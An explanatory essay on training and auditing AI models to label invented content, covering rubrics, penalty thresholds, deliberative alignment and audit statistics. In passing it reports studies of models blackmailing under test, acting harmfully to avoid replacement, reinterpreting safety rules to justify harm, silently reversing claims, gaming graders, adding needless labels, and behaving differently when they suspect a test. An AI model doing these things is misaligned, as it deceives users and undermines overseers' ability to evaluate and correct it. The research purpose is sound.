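Training works better when the answers discuss the model's values as well as show the right decision. Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in tests that tempted it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts using extra prompt instructions that made the model more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

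Another set of examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as the largest set of temptation transcripts. It contained only 3 million tokens, about a twenty-eighth as many. The most important step in making it was to have Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite it. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process.

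A developer could make labelling examples by having a model draft an answer, check it against the clause and rewrite it. Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a similar process in *Think-Reflect-Revise* to make safety examples for models that read images and text. They allowed up to five revision attempts and threw away any example that still failed.

In Kutasov and colleagues' examples, the reasoning was part of the answer that users would see. This complicates labelling, because a fairy tale followed by a paragraph on why it needs no label would be more annoying than a fairy tale with a label. The reasons could go into separate conversations instead of the stories, for example one in which the editor of a satirical website asks whether every article needs a tag.

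The answers will contain some false reports about real firms, so each report should be kept with the request for it, as the chat results from Slocum and colleagues suggest. It would also be sensible to spread the reports over many firms, so that the training data doesn't contain hundreds of reports of the same bank failing.

### A rubric with separate scores

A grader, whether a person or another model, should give each answer three scores:

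- Decision: did the model choose the response that the clause calls for?
- Wording: if the answer has a label, does it identify what is invented, and is it in the right place?
- Fiction: is the piece good, and does it make the false claim that the user asked for?

Weng and colleagues scored safety, general quality and format separately, and gave no credit for refusing to answer an ordinary question. They then added the scores, so a high score in one category could still offset a low score in another, as it could with a single overall score. In training a model to label untrue content, lively prose could therefore make up for a missing label. Requiring a minimum on each score would prevent that.

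The grader should judge the fiction with any label removed, because a grader biased against labels might otherwise mark down the whole story. To judge the decision whether to label, the grader needs information about which banks are real.

### Three ways to train

In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example answers. This teaches the wording and position of a label well, since they vary little from one text to another. The model has more trouble learning when a label is due, because it has to work out the rule from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this kind of indirect learning leads to poorly placed boundaries between what a model will and won't do.

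In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer can penalize one error more than another, which imitation doesn't directly allow. But the model will also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. If the grader gives credit for any label containing the word "fiction", the model may learn to add the word where it doesn't help the reader.

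Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the policy itself. OpenAI put the relevant policy in the prompt, had a model reason about it before answering, and then deleted the policy from the prompt. Supervised training on the results taught the model to recall the policy without seeing it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a grader that could read the policy. According to OpenAI, o1 resisted harmful requests better as a result and refused fewer harmless ones. Training on a labelling policy would similarly need to reduce both missing labels and unnecessary ones.

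Later work has reduced the resources the method needs. *STAR-1* (2025) used about 1,000 examples and set out an objective, rules and suitable responses for each category of risk. A labelling clause would fit that format easily. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) had a stronger model write the reasoning that a weaker model learned from.

Li and colleagues added a stage before the usual fine-tuning, in which the model reads many documents about its specification. They tested whether AI agents would do something harmful to avoid being replaced. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% on one model and from 54% to 7% on another. Training based on the supervised part of deliberative alignment reduced it to 48% and 14%. With enough examples, though, that simpler training nearly matched their method on one of the models.

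Reasoning over the policy looks most useful for requests that combine several features, such as a real bank, a plausible purpose and a program that will post the text without anyone reading it. For a simple request, such as a story about a fox, it wastes computation. A developer could reasonably use supervised examples to teach the wording, policy documents to teach the reasons, and reinforcement learning to balance the two errors, but nobody has tested that combination on labels.

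### How penalties set the threshold

Suppose a missed label costs a, a needless label costs b, and p is the chance that the policy requires a label on a given text. Leaving the label off costs pa on average, and adding it costs (1 − p)b. The model should therefore add the label when pa > (1 − p)b, or

p > b / (a + b)

If the penalty is 9 for a missing label (a) and 1 for a needless one (b), the threshold is 10%. Across 100 requests that each have a 12% chance of requiring a label, a model that labels all of them will, on average, be right 12 times and add 88 needless labels, for a total penalty of 88. Labelling none of them would bring a penalty of 12 × 9 = 108. Labelling them all therefore gives the lower penalty, even though most of the labels are needless. A developer who dislikes this result should change the penalties.

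Here p is the model's estimate of the probability that the clause applies, not the chance of harm. For instance, the model may be unable to tell whether a bank in the request exists. The penalties a and b account for harm. In the earlier invented figures, a label on the bank report prevented 6 units of harm and did the novelist 1 unit of harm, so omitting it causes a net harm of 5. With a = 5 and b = 1, the threshold is about 17%. For satire, where a label can spoil the joke, a might be 1 and b might be 3, giving a threshold of 75%, so a single pair of penalties would not suit all invented text.

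*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to questions that a model may be unable to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The paper recommends stating this threshold in the prompt. Developers would struggle to agree on one penalty, but a single model could do well under any penalty if it is told the threshold. A company could likewise set a low threshold for adding labels in a program that posts automatically and a high one in a novelist's writing tool.

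*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can erase the difference in size between penalties. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the bank prompt and labels four. The labelled answers earn 0 and the others −9, so the average is −4.5, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the answers count as +1 and −1. If the model labels four of eight fox stories, the unlabelled ones earn 0 and the others −1. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so these answers also count as +1 and −1.

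With the nine-to-one ratio gone, the model would tend towards a threshold of 50% instead of 10%. Scores for the quality of the fiction would complicate the calculation but wouldn't reliably restore the ratio.

To fix this, He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Because very large penalties can then dominate training, they also scaled those penalties down as training went on. They tested this on a model that could either answer a question or decline. As the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the highest target. Whether a model's labelling would respond as well to a target is an open question.

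### What user ratings would teach

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are easy to collect, but training on them alone would probably teach the model to stop adding labels. The novelist sees "FICTIONAL" in the headline as a word to delete. The bank's customer never rates the answer, and even a novelist whose draft later causes trouble has usually rated it by then. In the formula, these ratings set a to nearly zero, so the threshold approaches 100% and the model almost never adds a label.

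*RLHS* (2025) found a related problem when models gave people advice about decisions. Training on immediate ratings made users more satisfied at first but less happy in hindsight, and the advice helped them less. Showing raters a simulation of what happened next improved the training. In that study, however, the raters were also the people the advice affected. A novelist who sees a simulation of their text causing a panic at the bank might still prefer an unlabelled copy, because the panic would harm other people.

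It might be better to ask two groups. Users could rate how well the text serves their purpose, while other people could see only the copied report and say what they believe and what they would do. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

### Four ways it can fail

If the model is responding to the word "news", it will label a story about a fox who reads the news but may not label an invented statement from a real bank's regulator. This is quick to detect with pairs of prompts that differ only in that word, because the model's answer changes between them. The obvious remedy is to add more such pairs to the training data.

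A model that labels all fiction will do very well on a test that checks only for missed labels. Its unnecessary labels show up in fairy tales, poems and ordinary chapters, which should almost never carry one. The likely causes are too high a penalty for missed labels and too few training examples of fiction without a label.

The model may also treat a label as permission. Asked for a fake evacuation order for a real town, it might write one with "FICTION" at the top. To detect this, a developer can send the same harmful request with and without an offer to label the result, and check that the offer doesn't make the model more willing to comply. Li and colleagues found that models similarly reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. Two models did this at rates of 20% and 6% when the specification gave only rules. Adding explanations reduced the rates to 2% and 0%, while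 adding more detailed rules reduced them to 12% and 2%. These results are some reason to explain the clause's last sentence to the model as well as state it.

The fourth failure is that a model can silently correct the falsehood it was asked to write. This is harder to spot, because the text has no label and may read well. The novelist asks for a report of a bank failure and gets one in which the regulator confirms that deposits are safe, or the teacher asks for a study with a flawed method and gets a sound one. This could easily happen with a model that has learned to avoid false statements, unless its training makes a clear exception for fiction.

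### Evidence on silent correction

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues studied silent correction in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words each. The documents in each pair differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise the documents, and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim faithfully.

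Every model was less faithful when it disagreed with the document. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and tended to be larger in bigger and more capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and when it disagreed with a document, it reported the claims faithfully 66.7% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 4.2 points to 31.2. The type of error also changed, with the share of that model's safety-topic summaries that reversed the document's claim without saying so rising from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of false or harmful claims were the rejected answers in the preference pairs. When they rebuilt another model's pairs so that faithful summaries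 were the preferred answers, its gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

Simply telling models to be faithful was less dependable. The instruction usually helped, but it made five of fifteen models worse. One of them had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer, which the researchers counted as faithful. The instruction forbade adding any opinion or judgment, so it discouraged these disclaimers.

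The experiment tested summarising, where a model has a source to preserve, and a model might behave quite differently when a novelist asks it to invent something. Even among summaries, tone affected the results. When models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, they rarely reversed a claim and more often softened it. The models also showed little or no gap on subjects where they had no firm belief. If the same holds for fiction, a model is more likely to silently correct the Armada entry, which contradicts well-known history, than a report about an invented bank.

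The remedy for labelling would be similar to the rebuilt pairs. The preferred answer would depict the bank's failure as severely as requested, with a separate label if the clause requires one, and the rejected answer would soften the failure without saying so. Replacing the real bank with an invented one is acceptable only because the model tells the novelist about the change.

Reasoning before answering might make silent correction worse. When Zahraei and colleagues asked models to think step by step, the gap for the largest Llama model they tested rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. These models had not learned a labelling policy, so deliberative alignment might avoid this problem, but a developer who uses it should check.

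Claude Sonnet, using step-by-step reasoning, summarised documents that were presented as factual reports and made claims it disagreed with on safety topics. In 57.5% of these summaries, it recast the document as parody or a thought experiment. A model trained heavily to label fiction could plausibly do this more often, and call a true but surprising report invented. The training set should therefore include sincere documents with unlikely claims, which the model has to summarise without a fiction label.

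## Auditing whether the policy works

After training, the developer needs to know how often the model still leaves out needed labels, how often it adds needless ones, and whether the labels help later readers. Researchers have audited how well models follow whole specifications and have counted disclaimers in medical answers. Neither kind of study was designed to measure truth labels on fiction, so a labelling audit has to adapt their methods.

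### Fixing the policy and writing the requests

The auditor should first choose one version of the policy to test against. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so a model may fail a clause because it is older than the clause. The auditor should also record the date, the model version and the system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation). Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. A careless edit to the prompt could also stop a model from labelling fiction or counterfactuals, without any retraining.

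The next step is to write test requests, some that need a label and some that don't. Matched prompts like those used in training work well, but they need to be ones the model hasn't seen. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a similar test that OpenAI built for its whole Spec. With help from models such as GPT-5, they wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses and gave each conversation a rubric for what counts as compliance. To check a rubric, they wrote sample answers, had people mark each as compliant or not, and looked at whether grading with the rubric gave the same verdicts.

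For the bank report, the sample answers could include one with "FICTION" in the headline, one with only a note outside the text, and one in which the regulator confirms that deposits are safe. If the rubric passes the third answer, it doesn't detect silent correction.

OpenAI's test has fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view. An audit of a single labelling clause can include many more, such as 200 requests that need a label and 200 that don't, spread across news reports, official notices, study abstracts and satire.

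Zhang and colleagues show how to find difficult requests to include. They gave twelve models requests that bring two values into conflict, scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. AI judges found fault with the answers of all five OpenAI models on 0.7% of the requests where those models disagreed least, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Requests that divide models are useful in a labelling audit, but the auditor should report those results separately, because the requests are much harder than what most users ask.

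### Measuring agreement between judges

At least three people should read each request and decide whether the policy calls for a label. They should do this before seeing any answers and without knowing what the writer of the request intended. When they grade the answers later, they shouldn't know which model wrote them.

The auditor then has to report how often the judges agreed. The raw percentage is too flattering, since people who guess will often agree by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

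κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zhang and colleagues asked three AI judges whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's Spec. On average, pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers. The judges flagged about 40% of answers as problems, and flagging at random at that rate would produce 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate.

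One of the disputes was about a disclaimer. A user had asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk, and the model replied that it had no access to any bank's real method and gave a simplified teaching example. One judge accepted this, but another objected that the answer never said the model wasn't a licensed financial professional. Judges of a labelling policy could easily disagree in the same way about whether "serious harm" includes a rumour about a small charity.

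If people reach only moderate agreement on the labelling clause, the developer should rewrite the clause before testing the model. Dropping the disputed requests instead would leave mostly easy ones and make the model look better than it is.

### Running the model and grading its answers

The auditor should run each request in an ordinary chat, with a developer's instructions (for example, from a writing tool that needs a fixed format), and with the model acting as an agent that can publish. Results should be reported separately for each setting, because a single average would hide an agent that posts unlabelled reports. Repeating each request a few times also helps, because a model may add a label on one run and omit it on the next.

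An agent shouldn't post false reports to a real account during a test. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a language model simulated an agent's tool replies. A second model then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. With a basic simulator, the second model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the matching code, records of past tool replies and read-only network services, the second model chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Those were coding tasks, and a social media account is probably easier to simulate.

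People can grade a sample of the answers and a model can grade the rest, as long as the auditor checks the model's grades against the human ones. Guo and Wolfe's grader reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes only if the median score is 6 or 7.

Recording only pass or fail doesn't show how a model failed. A model that openly refuses and one that silently reverses a claim could have the same failure rate, so Zahraei and colleagues had their grader sort summaries into eight kinds of response. The grader's kappa was 0.869 on the eight kinds and 0.952 on the simpler question of whether the summary was faithful. A labelling audit could likewise separately count refusals, invented names, notes outside the text and softened claims.

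### Showing the copied text to strangers

A model can follow the policy and still mislead later readers if the labels don't work. To test the labels, the auditor can recruit people who know nothing about the requests and show them only what someone might copy, such as the whole bank report, its most alarming paragraph, or a screenshot cropped below the headline. The auditor should choose these excerpts before seeing where the model put its labels.

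The audit should show one group the labelled version and another the same text without the label, then ask both groups what happened at the bank and what a customer should do. Asking whether people noticed the label isn't enough, because the deepfake experiments found that people can accept a warning and still rely on the content.

If 40% of people believe the unlabelled report and 25% believe the labelled one, the label has prevented 15/40, or 37.5%, of the false beliefs, which is a rough estimate of r for that crop. Detecting a difference this large four times out of five takes about 150 people in each group. Some participants should also see a genuine news report afterwards, to check whether the label makes them doubt real news.

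The participants are later readers too, so the auditor must tell them before they leave that the bank hasn't failed. The auditor can also show the same excerpts to AI assistants and ask whether the bank has failed.

### What a balanced test hides

Suppose the model labels 170 of the 200 requests that need a label (85%) and 30 of the 200 that don't (15%). Each rate has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 5 percentage points either way.

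These results look decent on a test set where half of the requests need a label, but the share is much smaller in real use. If it is 2%, 200 of every 10,000 requests need a label and 9,800 don't.

| Invented figures | Test set (400 requests) | Real use (10,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled rightly | 170 | 170 |
| Missed labels | 30 | 30 |
| Needless labels | 30 | 1,470 |
| Rightly left clean | 170 | 8,330 |
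| Correct decisions | 85% | 85% |
| Labels that were warranted | 85% | about 10% |

The model makes the right decision equally often in both columns, yet only about 10% of its labels are warranted in real use. Most users who see a label won't have needed one, and they may learn to ignore or delete labels. The share of warranted labels depends heavily on how many requests need one. If 5% of requests needed a label instead of 2%, about 23% of the labels would be warranted.

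This model could be worse than one that never labels anything. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a missed label and 1 for a needless one, its errors total 30 × 5 + 1,470 = 1,620, while never labelling would total 200 × 5 = 1,000. The model does better only if a missed label is more than about 8.6 times as bad as a needless one.

For half of the labels to be warranted, the rate of needless labels would have to fall from 15% to about 1.7%. A set of 200 requests is too small to confirm that, because only three or four would get needless labels. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 2,600 requests that need no label. Most of these can be ordinary poems and stories, which take seconds to check for a label.

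A test set can also make the model look worse than it is, because its no-label requests probably include many near misses, such as the fox who learns to read the news. Suppose the model labels 15% of near misses but only 1% of ordinary fiction, and near misses are 5% of the real requests that need no label. The model would add about 167 needless labels per 10,000 requests instead of 1,470, and half of its labels would be warranted. The auditor therefore needs to know how common each kind of request is in real use.

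### Replaying real requests

Williams and colleagues found a fairly simple way to use real requests before a model's release. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

One test examined whether replaying conversations could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly predicted the right direction in 7 of 13, little better than chance. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, though one was 21 times too low.

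The auditor could replay several thousand real requests for fiction and have people judge which ones needed a label. This would show what share of real requests need a label and how often the model errs. But a grader's mistakes matter more with a realistic mix of requests. In the example above, the model rightly leaves 8,330 texts unlabelled and misses 30 labels. If the grader wrongly reports a missed label in 1% of those 8,330 texts, it will produce 83 false alarms, nearly three times the number of real misses. People should check every missed label that the grader reports.

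Outsiders without access to a developer's conversations can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a million chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. On average, the predictions were within about a factor of three of the real misbehaviour rates for three recent OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which WildChat hardly covers. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to estimate how often a model adds needless labels in chat, but probably not to judge an agent that publishes.

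General alignment scores can't replace this work, because a model could score well and still label every fairy tale as untrue. Sheahan and Carroll also had a model check replies to WildChat prompts for any misbehaviour, and ranked models by how often it found some. Their ranking of 11 models almost matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which invents long conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. One explanation they offer is that both rankings mostly reflect general quality.

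### Comparing versions of a model

Repeating an audit on each new model shows whether labels are disappearing. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) did this for medical disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They put 500 patients' questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

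The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later years include other companies' models, so the trend partly reflects which models were in the study. But the rate also fell across OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and none for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewed them by hand. They counted only statements about the model's own limits, so advice to see a doctor didn't qualify. A labelling audit needs an equally clear definition of a label, and the same one for every version. A search for the word "fiction" would miss the label "Written for a novel" and would wrongly count a story in which a character reads fiction.

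However, the study didn't assess which questions needed a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues want one in every medical answer, so they see any fall as a loss. The same count would be hard to interpret for fiction. The model in the example labels 16.4% of real requests when only 2% need a label, so a fall to 2% could mean that it had stopped adding needless labels or necessary ones.

Overall scores for following a specification have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported early results in which its models followed the Spec better than its best system from May 2024. On Guo and Wolfe's later test, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because their test doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how common such requests are. Some of the rise reflects changes to the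 Spec since the older models were trained.

*SpecEval* (2025) automatically audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Chan doubts that a gap between 95% and 98% is necessarily meaningful, and warns that pressure to publish high scores could lead developers to write vaguer rules. A rule such as "Label fiction where appropriate" would be very easy to pass. It would be more informative to publish separate rates of missed and needless labels than a single score, along with the policy text and an estimate of both rates in real use.

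### Conversations and copies that auditors can't see

Privacy limits which requests an auditor can replay. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' applications. These exclusions are mostly sensible, but they would remove many of the requests where labels matter most, such as those from writing tools, automated publishing programs and novelists who attach a manuscript. Removing personal details could also delete the real name that made a label necessary. A developer could ask companies that run writing tools to audit their own traffic and share only the totals.

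The developer also can't see what happens after the novelist copies the report. An audit can measure how well a label works on a given excerpt, but not how often users delete the label or the text reaches strangers. The developer could ask willing users a few weeks later what they did with the text. It could also keep a public record of incidents, as Chan recommends for serious breaches of a specification. Both would undercount the harm, since hoaxers won't answer the survey and the developer never hears about many accidents.

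Results in English may not hold in other languages. RealityTest, a benchmark released by the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2026, covers five languages in text and speech. It tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, rather than whether they label untrue content, but a labelling audit could cover a similar range of languages and formats. Native speakers should write the requests, because the form of an official notice or a satirical column varies from country to country. Each language also needs a full set of requests. Dividing 200 requests among five languages leaves 40 for each, which increases the margin of error on an 85% result from 5 percentage points to about 11.

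### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects an audit may label more carefully than it does for real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seemed to reveal the tests. A bare request for "a realistic news report that a real bank has failed" might look just as artificial. Replaying a real conversation avoids most of these cues.

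Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour as agents in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

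An informal experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative, according to the post. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

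Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects audit results. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. Reading a model's written reasoning may not settle the question either, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

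A model might label everything if it thinks a labelling audit is testing for misinformation, or nothing if it thinks the audit is testing creative writing. The auditor can estimate the size of this effect by running the same requests three times, once unchanged, once with a line saying the test is about misleading text, and once with a line saying it is about the quality of the fiction. If the rate of missed labels is 15% in the first run, 3% in the second and 40% in the third, the 15% depends heavily on what the model assumed about the test, and the auditor should trust the replayed conversations more.
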